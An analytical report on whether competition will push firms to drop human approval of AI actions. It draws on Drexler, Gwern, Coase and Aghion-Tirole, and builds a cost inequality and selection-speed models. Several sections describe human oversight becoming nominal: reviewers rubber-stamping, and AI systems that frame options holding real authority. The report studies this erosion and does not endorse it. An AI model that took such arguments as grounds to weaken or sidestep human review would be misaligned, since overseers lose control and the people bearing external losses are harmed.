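# When competition favours autonomous AI over human-directed AI services

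## AI services, autonomous agents and the argument from competition

A firm that uses artificial intelligence has to decide how much the AI may do before a person reviews its work. Some firms use bounded AI services, which perform a defined task on request and return the result, with limited permissions and for a limited time. Examples include translation software and a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct. A firm is human-directed as long as its people choose the goals and approve consequential actions, however much of the work the services do. Other firms use autonomous operation, in which AI systems choose and carry out consequential actions, such as placing orders or moving money, without a person approving each one.

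Writers on AI safety have argued since the early 2010s about whether autonomous agents or human-directed services will prevail. Many would prefer human direction, because a person who must approve an action can also stop it, but they worry that competition will not leave firms the choice. If firms that use autonomous AI earn more, they will gain market share and others will copy them, a process we can call selection for autonomy. This is an economic claim, and it could well hold in some markets but not others.

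### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case that advanced AI need not take the form of agents. In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out itself. Most writing on AI risk had pictured a single agent with very general abilities that could make itself more capable by rewriting itself. Drexler thought this picture drew too much on biology, and proposed describing AI systems by what they do for people, such as translating a text or designing a part.

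General capability then comes from having many services, including services that develop new ones. When a customer needs something that no existing system does, development services interpret the request, propose a design, and build, test and deliver a system for the task. Once this works for nearly any task, the services together can do what a general agent could. Drexler therefore treats "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" as equivalent to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents still exist in such a world as one of the products a customer can order.

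He reasons the same way about AI that improves AI. Advances in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks, including the AI research tasks that people still do, so AI will speed up those as well. People use research tools to build better ones, and each finished product stays as it is until its developers upgrade it, so no system needs to modify itself.

Drexler argues that general agents would add little because customers pay for results, and no single service needs every competence. A translation system doesn't need to be able to design spacecraft, and developers under pressure to make it run fast and cheaply will leave such extras out. A general agent would have to contain all the same functions as the separate services, so bundling them saves no work and hides them from inspection. When components are separate, developers can test each one, compare rival versions, and use one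 system to look for faults in another's proposals. Drexler still writes that someone will probably build general agents unless actively prevented, because so many people want to.

His report concedes part of the argument from competition. Where AI makes better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, he expects competition to push people to hand those decisions over. His examples of such "tactical" decisions are missile defence and high-frequency trading. He denies that the same pressure applies to strategy. Strategic plans run for months or years, so quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. An executive in a hurry can choose among those options on instinct. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear planners have done for decades.

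This is a good argument that executives will want to keep their authority, but a weaker one that competition will let them. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. In a company, the more powerful people are the owners, who can move their money to a rival with better returns. Much of commerce, including pricing, purchasing, lending and scheduling, also falls between missile guidance and grand strategy. In a sympathetic review of the report (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander noted that if advisory services are less effective than agents, there will be pressure to build agents, and he could not see why Drexler thought otherwise. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring post on Strange Cities, lists questions Drexler says little about, including when people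 would want agents even if they had powerful non-agentic systems.

### Why tools might lose to agents

The opposing case had already been made when Drexler's report appeared. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues against an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work the way Google Maps does. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would best serve some measure and then displays the answer with its reasons, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought developers could nearly always choose the safer option of displaying the answer.

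Gwern's economic argument is that much of the money comes from the last step, acting on the advice. If a stock will be worth buying for only a few microseconds, people want the profit from the trade rather than excellent advice about it. An approval loop, in which work waits for a person to review and authorise it, adds latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much better software can speed up the whole process. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, improving the software cannot make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed.

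Keeping a person in the process also becomes a bigger disadvantage as the software improves. If software needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it, dropping the approval shortens the process from ten minutes to nine, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once the software needs only six seconds, dropping the approval shortens the process from 66 seconds to six, making it eleven times as fast.

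Besides slowing the system down, the person may stop adding anything. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves the machine proposed, and this still won games. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing machine could exploit, even clicks on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. But chess is close to the most favourable case for removing people, because the rules are fixed, the result is immediate and indisputable, and losing a game doesn't lead to lawsuits. Gwern allows that legal regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but holds that the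 pressure toward them will always exist.

The other half of the essay concerns learning. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act, so with enough data and time to explore it should do at least as well. Gwern argues that in practice it does better, because it can choose what to learn from and where to use computation. The toy problem of finding the cut-off on a scale that separates two classes illustrates the size of the gain. If a system is given random examples, the number it needs grows like 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed. If it picks its own examples, it can halve the remaining interval each time, and the number grows like log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength after learning from records of human games, then surpassed all human players by playing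 against itself.

This half of the case applies to firms much less than it first appears to. A system can choose its training examples, or play millions of games inside a data centre, without permission to spend a company's money. A developer can therefore train a system as an agent and then sell it as a service that answers one question at a time. The argument would still apply to learning from live operations. A purchasing system that is allowed to try a new supplier learns how that supplier performs, while a system that can only recommend the supplier learns this only if somebody takes the advice. Drexler would answer that developers can pool experience from every deployed copy, as makers of self-driving cars do. Pooling makes up some of the difference, but it cannot supply results from actions that nobody took.

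### Specialisation and foundation models

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are better seen as specialised for different jobs than as competitors. Most of a language model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text in a fixed body of data. No developer could run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak calls the resulting model an "intelligence forklift" and estimates that it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5. A light adapter then turns it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent.

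Barak grants that people will build agents, that they will be useful, and that restricting AI to tools would forgo some of the economic benefit. He therefore answers the argument about learning but not the one about speed and cost. His figure also describes an earlier generation of models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues, contrary to Barak, that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. A cheap adapter can also count against Barak's case, because if nearly all the cost goes into the forklift, his term for the underlying model, anyone who has the forklift can have the agent for little more.

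A related criticism is that Drexler did not foresee the rise of foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* came out just before they became dominant. The 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* uses invented numbers to show how they change the economics of automation. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, firms will automate slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion, automating ten tasks costs about $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and firms automate many tasks at once. A few companies then supply the base models, and a fault in one of these may turn up in everything built on it. Specialised versions remain in use because they are cheaper to run.

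Readers of the post disagreed about how badly this weakens Drexler's argument. Its author maintained that GPT-4 was still a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. A commenter replied that GPT-4's developer sold it as a service as a business strategy, and that little in the technology required it to remain one. In his newsletter *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with correctly predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services.

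Another comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* deals more directly with the economics of why firms would stick to services when people were already setting GPT-4 up to act by itself and make money. The commenter thought Drexler would answer that a million other people are trying the same thing with the same model, so the autonomous system earns only an ordinary return. On this view, an advantage over the rest of the economy has to come from something private, such as an established business that the AI can slot into, and people will be overseeing that business. This plausibly explains why an agent alone would not earn unusual profits, but not why the established business would keep people in that role.

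Drexler restated his view in June 2025 in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay in his newsletter, AI Prospects. He admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. He interprets what the industry calls agentic systems as large models directing specialised ones, with generality as one more specialised role. He argues that the economics favour this arrangement because the computation needed for training rises with roughly the square of model size, so the computation that trains one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could train 100 models with 50 billion each. He wants people to direct the AI systems' work. But a coordinating model can assign work just as well without human direction, and Drexler warns that one with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

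Foundation models change competition between firms because a human-directed firm and its autonomous rival can rent the same model from the same supplier. The two firms then differ in the permissions they give the model.

### Degrees of autonomy

Companies give AI services permissions in small steps. A company might, for example, install a service in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, and widen its role over time.

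| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | Matches each invoice to an order and a delivery, and drafts the payment | Approve every payment |
| 2. Routine paying | Pays matched invoices from known suppliers below a set limit | Set the limit and handle the exceptions |
| 3. Managing payables | Decides whom to pay when, takes early-payment discounts, settles disputes within a budget | Set the budget and review reports afterwards |
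| 4. Running the treasury | Moves cash between accounts, borrows, invests the surplus, renegotiates terms | Set broad goals and keep the power to shut it off |

The same model could do all four jobs. Level 1 is plainly a bounded service inside a human-directed firm, and level 4 is plainly autonomous operation. Most people would still call level 2 human-directed, since people make all the large decisions and wrongly paying a small invoice is seldom a disaster. Level 3 is arguable, depending on the size of the budget and whether anyone reads the reports.

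Later steps down the table can save less labour than earlier ones while adding more risk. If the company receives 2,000 invoices a month and a clerk spends three minutes on each, checking them at level 1 takes 100 hours. If nine invoices in ten are routine, level 2 cuts that to ten hours. Going from level 3 to level 4 might save a treasurer only a few hours, while exposing the company to a bad loan rather than a bad invoice. This fits Drexler's view that competitive pressure is strongest for small, frequent decisions. Gwern could fairly object that labour is the wrong measure at the highest level, where better or faster use of the company's cash may be worth far more than a treasurer's time.

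### The claim under test

Agents are already ordinary commercial products. At the end of 2026, they work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that AI companies keep making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

The open question is therefore which firms survive, not whether anyone builds agents, which Drexler and Gwern never disagreed about much. The claim under test is that in a market where human-directed firms and autonomous operators have access to the same AI models, the human-directed firms will lose business until few or none remain. This claim bears on larger worries, including gradual disempowerment (people losing their influence as AI takes over the work that gave it to them) and the evolutionary argument that markets will breed AI systems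 with undesirable traits, but it is narrower than either and easier to check.

A human-directed firm can lose by going out of business, or by giving up its human approvals one at a time, moving from level 1 to level 4 while keeping its name, staff and customers. The second kind of loss is probably more common, since changing a permission is much easier than founding a company, and counting bankruptcies would miss it.

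Gwern expects firms to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". How much worse they would have to be depends on how much harm a mistake does and who bears it, and on how long human approval takes and what it costs in wages. These factors differ enormously between a trading desk and a hospital.

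## The cost comparison that decides which firm wins

If a human-directed firm and an autonomous rival rent the same AI model and sell the same thing, which one competition favours depends on how much human approval costs and how much it saves. The comparison below is this report's own rather than an established result, though its terms come from standard economics. It has five terms, all in dollars per task except λ.

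- *r* is the cost of human review, mostly the reviewer's time.
- *d* is the cost of waiting for the review, such as a sale lost to a quicker rival.
- *e* is the extra loss to expect if nobody reviews the task, whoever suffers it.
- λ is the share of that extra loss that the firm itself ends up paying for, from 0 to 1.
- *m* is whatever customers pay extra for human direction, plus whatever the law charges for its absence.

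The human-directed firm spends *r* + *d* that its rival doesn't spend. The rival pays λ*e* in extra losses and is worse off by *m*. The human-directed firm therefore holds its own when

*r* + *d* ≤ λ*e* + *m*

Suppose review takes $20 of someone's time and the wait costs $5, for a total of $25. The AI alone gets 2% of tasks wrong, review reduces this to 1%, and each error costs $10,000. Customers pay nothing extra and there is no legal charge, so *m* is zero. Skipping review adds 1% of $10,000 to the expected loss, so *e* is $100. Review is therefore worth paying for only if the firm bears at least a quarter of the loss, which makes the break-even λ 0.25.

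Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same rule for deciding when a person should check a figure that software has read from an invoice or a bank statement. Review is worthwhile when its cost, plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, is less than the expected loss from accepting the figure unchecked. This holds when the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *r*<sub>H</sub> − *c*/*L*, where *r*<sub>H</sub> is the error rate after review, *c* the cost of review and *L* the cost of an error. With the numbers above, and counting the wait as part of *c*, the threshold is 98.75%, so the AI in the example, which is right 98% of the time, should have a reviewer. Lonkar acknowledges leaving out delay, but the formula also has no term for who bears the loss. That gap is more serious for competition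 between firms, because a firm can ignore losses that others bear.

### Changing one term at a time

| Change to the example | *r* + *d* | *e* | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $100 | 0.25 |
| Reviewer's time costs $40 | $45 | $100 | 0.45 |
| Waiting costs $100 | $120 | $100 | 1.2 (out of reach) |
| An error costs $1,000 | $25 | $10 | 2.5 (out of reach) |
| An error costs $100,000 | $25 | $1,000 | 0.025 |
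| The AI errs on 0.2% of tasks and review halves this | $25 | $10 | 2.5 (out of reach) |
| Customers pay $15 extra for human direction | $25 | $100 | 0.10 |
| Review catches nothing | $25 | $0 | None |

Where the break-even λ is above 1, a firm that had to pay for all the harm it does would still drop the approval step, because the reviewer costs more than the errors. Since λ and *e* are multiplied, a very small value of either leaves almost no benefit from the other. But *m* is added separately, so it can keep people in charge even when their review achieves nothing. A fine for skipping a required review is also part of *m*, multiplied by the probability that an audit finds the breach.

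The row on better AI gives a reason to doubt that approval will last. If reviewers still catch half of all errors and an error still costs $10,000, approval costs more than it saves once the AI alone errs on fewer than one task in 200, even for a firm that bears the whole loss. Firms may respond to better AI by giving it bigger tasks, which would raise the cost of an error again, but I would not count on that to offset the drop in the error rate.

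The cost of an error and *d* probably matter most when comparing markets, because they vary much more than wages do. An hour of a specialist's time might cost ten times an hour of a clerk's, while the harm from an error can range from the loss of a few cents to a death. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, shows how the stakes affect a system that passes doubtful cases to a person. When a missed case cost 5 in the study's units, the system with human review cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). It was 19.2% cheaper than full automation when a miss cost 10, and 78.4% cheaper when a miss cost 100.

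### Why the comparison runs task by task

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm. Economists now call the costs of using a market "transaction costs", and Coase (1991), in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, counts inspections among them. Reviewing an AI's work is much the same kind of inspection, though it usually takes place inside the firm.

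His method of comparing costs at the margin suits approvals, since a firm can drop one kind of approval and keep the rest. In the accounts payable department described earlier, a clerk spends three minutes checking an invoice, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. Suppose that checking prevents one wrong payment per 200 invoices, and that the money could not be recovered. The company bears the whole loss, so λ is 1, and the check is worth making only on invoices above $400. A company would therefore let software pay small invoices and have people check the large ones.

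Coase also considered reasons for firms to exist that are unrelated to efficiency. Buyers might prefer goods made by firms, though he thought this unimportant in practice. Some people might enjoy directing others enough to accept lower earnings. He doubted that this was common, but noted in a footnote that some small shopkeepers reportedly earned less than their assistants. An owner who likes to stay in charge could likewise accept lower earnings to run a human-directed firm, whereas Drexler's executives would be spending their shareholders' money to keep their authority. Coase's remarks on taxes are closer to the legal part of *m*. A sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same exchanges within one firm, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. A charge on unapproved AI actions would similarly favour human-directed firms.

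### Losses that fall on other people

An external cost is a cost of a firm's activity that outsiders bear, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. In the comparison, the external cost of going without review is (1 − λ)*e*, the part of *e* that the firm doesn't pay.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, describes a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Three steers destroy $6 of crops a year and four destroy $10, while a fence costs $9 a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for all the damage, he will build the fence for four steers but not for three, which is also the cheapest arrangement for the two together. If he had to pay for only half the damage, four steers would cost him $5 a year, so he would not build the $9 fence, even though it would save $10 of crops.

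Human review works like the fence. In the worked example, it costs $25 and prevents $100 of loss, so it makes people as a whole better off. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss saves just $10 by reviewing, so it does better to stop. Competition then favours autonomy, even though each unreviewed task leaves people as a whole $75 worse off. If review costs more than the total loss it prevents, the autonomous firm wins because it is the better firm, even if others bear some of the loss.

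Coase is best known for showing that liability would make no difference to the outcome if bargaining were free. A farmer with no right to compensation would offer the cattle-raiser up to $3 to give up the third steer, so keeping it costs the cattle-raiser $3 whether or not he is liable. By the same reasoning, the people at risk from an unreviewed AI would jointly pay for the $25 reviewer. But real bargains require people to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that it is kept. Someone whom a faulty lending system will turn down next year can't do any of this, so whom the law holds liable matters a good deal. Coase did not conclude that whoever causes harm should always pay, because the victim can sometimes avoid the damage more cheaply, for instance by leaving a strip of land unplanted, and government regulation has its own costs.

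### Approval without control

So far we have assumed that the reviewer really checks. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss still has formal authority.

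A human-directed firm can end up in the same position with its AI. It still pays *r* and *d*, but *e* falls towards zero because the approver changes nothing. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss investigates less when she has many subordinates, when the decision is urgent, and when the subordinate's proposals are usually good. All of these are likely in a firm that uses a lot of capable AI. Their result on urgency also means that cutting *d* affects the other terms. If hurrying the reviewer halves both the review cost and the wait, to $12.50 in all, but reduces the improvement in accuracy from one percentage point to a quarter of a point, *e* drops to $25 and the break-even λ doubles to 0.5. Aghion and Tirole add that ordinary measures of return ignore the boss's time and attention. A complete figure for *r* would include the value of whatever else she could have done with them.

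*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a person working alongside an AI. The AI costs money to develop but makes no effort over each decision. The person does, and is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI improves. In one numerical example, the person wants exactly what the firm wants and, working alone, would always find the best option. When the firm adds an AI that finds it half the time, the person makes half the effort. A quarter of the time neither finds it, and the firm's payoff falls by a quarter, whoever has the final say. A perfect AI would eliminate the loss. The assumptions are extreme, but the example shows why *e* depends on the reviewer's incentives as well as skill.

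Whoever prepares the options also has some control over the choice. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. This weakens Drexler's picture of the busy executive choosing on instinct among excellent options. By the stricter standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the system in practice. Adding explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

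Firms can fairly easily test whether their reviewers are catching errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, notes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. In the worked example, 1,000 tasks contain about 20 errors, and the reviewer should stop about ten. If the records show no overrides, the firm is paying $25,000 for sign-offs that catch no errors. The same paper suggests planting known faults to see how many the reviewer catches.

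Review can even do harm, which makes *e* negative. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral*, the AI alone was right 92.7% of the time. Passing doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered this to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. To be useful, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on those cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates a break-even price for human review that accounts for errors by both the reviewer and the automated system. The calculation counts against automation the frauds a reviewer would have caught and the honest customers the system blocks, and counts in its favour the frauds the system blocks that a reviewer would have missed.

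### What the comparison leaves out

An average such as *e* is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion adds $1,000 to the expected loss on every task, ten times *e* in the example. Yet a firm that performs 100,000 tasks a year would suffer this loss about once a decade, and could meanwhile report higher profits than its careful rival every year until the rival closed. Its clean record would be weak evidence that such losses are rare. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases, or 30 years of this firm's work. A loss of that size may also exceed everything the firm owns, in which case λ is lowest for the largest losses.

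The comparison also assumes that only a person can review the AI's work. If a second AI system can catch half the errors for a few cents, both firms will use it, leaving fewer errors for a human to catch. If the error rate is then 1%, a person who halves it again brings *e* to $50, and the break-even λ rises to 0.5. It rises further if the person and the machine tend to catch the same errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which models the cost of automating work against the cost of verifying it, warns that AI checking AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

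One-off costs protect small firms for a while. Suppose that connecting an AI to a company's accounts, testing it and setting its permissions costs $500,000. A firm that bears none of the loss saves $25 a task by going autonomous, so it recovers the money after 20,000 tasks. A large bank might complete that many in a morning, while a small broker might take 20 years. The protection weakens as software suppliers spread this cost over many customers.

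Finally, the inequality compares the two firms at a single moment, but firms learn over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats an AI's authority as something to adjust continually as evidence about the AI comes in. Review that loses money this month can still be worth paying for if it shows how often the AI is wrong, and on what. People also get better at supervising with practice, as Aghion and Tirole note, but a year of careful approvals gives the firm the evidence it needs to stop requiring them.

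## How strongly markets remove less efficient firms

A firm that pays for approvals when dropping them would save money has a cost disadvantage, but this ruins the firm only if competition is strong enough. In the worked example, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends $15 more per task on review than it saves. If a task sells for $300, that is 5% of the price, and many firms survive with larger cost disadvantages.

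### Exit and imitation

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms much as nature selects organisms. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, so an inefficient firm with inefficient rivals is fairly safe.

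One of Alchian's examples applies directly to human approval. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he won't adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs, so they survive more often, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Likewise, managers could all sincerely promise to keep human approval while approvals became rarer across the market.

Besides exit, Alchian describes imitation, in which firms copy whatever the visibly successful ones have in common. Imitators can easily mistake luck for merit. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business may likewise have survived for a century through luck, and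 an autonomous operator may have been lucky to avoid a rare catastrophe so far. Firms could therefore copy autonomous operators even in markets where autonomy loses money in the long run.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built formal models of this kind of competition in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their models, firms follow routines. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink or look for better routines.

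### How long selection takes

Evolutionary economists often describe selection with the replicator equation, which comes from biology. Let *x* be the market share of autonomous operators and *s* their growth advantage, meaning their yearly growth rate minus that of human-directed firms. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *s* *x*(1 − *x*)

The autonomous operators' share, *x*, grows slowly at first because there are few of them, and slowly at the end because few customers are left to win. The odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), grow in proportion to e^(*st*). Going from a 1% share to 50% raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, which takes about 4.6/*s* years because ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

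| Growth advantage *s* | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 92 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The *s* that results from a 5% cost advantage depends on how much capital a firm needs to grow. Suppose the autonomous operator charges the same price as its rival and reinvests its extra five cents per dollar of sales. If it needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, it grows five percentage points faster, and *s* is 0.05. If it needs only ten cents of capital, *s* is 0.5. With the same cost advantage, autonomous operators could therefore take either 92 years or nine to win half the market. Imitation adds to *s*, because a firm that drops its approvals brings its existing customers with it.

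### Evidence from existing industries

Markets remove less efficient firms, but slowly. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of the research, reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in practically every country and industry studied. Quick removal would leave firms in the same industry about equally productive, but the survey reports wide gaps. In the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. The average ratio is above five in China and India, and Fox and Smeets found a ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish industries, including services. About 60 to 80% of a producer's productivity lead or lag carries over to the next year, and at that rate between a fifth and a half of it remains after three years.

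Newer figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) show no narrowing of the gaps. In the average US manufacturing industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th, up from 2.3 times in 1987. Better machinery explains part of this, but the ratio was still 1.7 after accounting for all inputs. A 5% disadvantage from human approval looks small by comparison, though it could put a barely surviving firm out of business.

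Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested more directly whether productive firms grow at the expense of others. They studied about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in the 2000s. In the typical sector, productivity accounted for only 14 to 19% of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country, and selection was no stronger in the two more free-market economies. The movement of jobs towards more productive firms typically contributed a tenth or less of a sector's productivity growth, and improvements within firms contributed the rest. If approvals follow the same pattern, far more of them will disappear because firms drop them than because the firms that use them close.

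Nearly all of productivity's effect on firms' growth in this study came from changes in productivity, not its level. Firms that had long been less productive than their rivals grew about as fast as those rivals, while firms that were falling behind grew more slowly. A company can therefore probably keep human approvals if they put it at the same disadvantage every year. But Gwern's arithmetic implies that waiting for a person becomes a bigger disadvantage as software improves, so a company that kept its approvals could fall further behind each year.

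One reason for weak selection is that efficient firms may take their advantage as profit. In French and Italian data, *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) found that more efficient firms had persistently higher profits but grew little or no faster. An autonomous operator could similarly keep its $15 a task as profit instead of cutting prices, which would put little competitive pressure on its human-directed rival. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found that fixed assets grew fastest at firms of middling productivity, rather than at the most productive firms. Selection may also be weakening. In *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) report that the movement of jobs between firms has declined since 2000 in all 19 countries they studied, and that employment responds less to changes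 in a firm's productivity.

Most of this evidence comes from established manufacturers, but AI services compete largely outside manufacturing. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed US businesses from their founding in 2004 through 2011 and found stronger selection in services, low-tech industries and less concentrated markets. But productivity explained only a modest part of firm survival, and profitability had no significant effect on survival and little on growth. This counts against the simple reinvestment story behind the calculation of *s*. The paper also cites research showing that some owners, like Coase's shopkeepers, accept poor results because they get other rewards from the work.

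Better management also spreads slowly, even though firms could copy it. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used a compulsory US survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in each of two waves. The survey scored each plant from 0 to 1 on 16 questions about practices such as tracking performance, setting targets and promoting people on merit. Plants with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet 27% used less than half of the practices, and the average score of about 0.6 rose by only 0.013 between 2010 and 2015. At that pace, it would take roughly 50 years to reach 0.75. About 40% of the variation in scores was between plants in the same firm, which could have copied each other without helping a competitor. Existing plants improved when a large new plant opened nearby, but only if managers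 often moved between their industry and the new plant's.

Autonomy could spread much faster than this. A plant that adopts better management has to retrain people and change habits. A firm that drops an approval step is slow only in deciding that this is safe. It then changes a setting and saves the reviewer's time at once.

### Market structure

Entry barriers, such as the licence a bank needs, keep autonomous start-ups out, but they don't stop licensed banks from removing human approval from their own AI services. They therefore do more to prevent human-directed firms from being driven out of the market than to prevent them from copying autonomous firms.

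Switching costs make customers slower to change supplier. Suppose a customer buys 1,000 tasks a year and an autonomous rival offers to pass on the whole $15 saving per task. If changing supplier requires $50,000 of retraining and data transfer, the customer needs more than three years to recover that money. Product differentiation has a similar effect, because customers who chose a supplier for its location, design or reputation, or because they like dealing with people, won't all leave over a 5% price difference.

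Market concentration can either preserve human review or speed its removal. A dominant firm with a profit of $50 a task can easily afford a $25 review, and no rival can undercut it. But it can just as easily drop the review, because customers who object have no other supplier to turn to and no careful competitor to compare it with. Dropping the review still gains it $25 a task, less its share of any extra losses. Market power therefore lets managers keep approvals that competition would have eliminated, but gives them no reason to. It also makes the outcome depend on very few decisions. Autonomy may take decades to spread through a market of 1,000 small firms, while a company with 80% of sales can switch most of the market in a week. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the management study, lists competition among four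 things that improve management, so a firm with little competition may also review badly.

Many competing firms may rely on the same few model suppliers. If a supplier makes automatic approval the default, thousands of customers may adopt it without comparing the costs. A supplier could also require human approval for certain uses. A supplier with enough market power could charge more for autonomous use, taking part of the saving that would otherwise give autonomous operators an advantage.

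Public bodies and non-profits are partly outside Alchian's test. A public hospital that spends more than a private one can stay open as long as the government covers the difference, and a charity can keep human caseworkers as long as donors pay for them. A government buyer can also require human approval in a contract, so that every bidder has to pay for it. If it instead takes the lowest bid without requiring human approval, it may favour autonomous AI more strongly than private customers would.

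### How lumpy AI services are

How concentrated these markets become depends partly on whether AI work divides into small services. The economist Robin Hanson considers this in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. A service is lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. Hanson compares the fear of one all-purpose AI with Marx's prediction that unregulated capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Most scholars now reject that prediction, because a firm gains by making something itself mainly when the work needs close coordination with its core decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

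The critics Hanson quotes think AI will be different. They argue that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, that systems trained on a whole task have outperformed systems assembled from parts, and that making every connection between parts understandable to people would be very uncompetitive. One of them, Peter McCluskey, estimates that having people check each subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours to months. Hanson replies that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones will need more.

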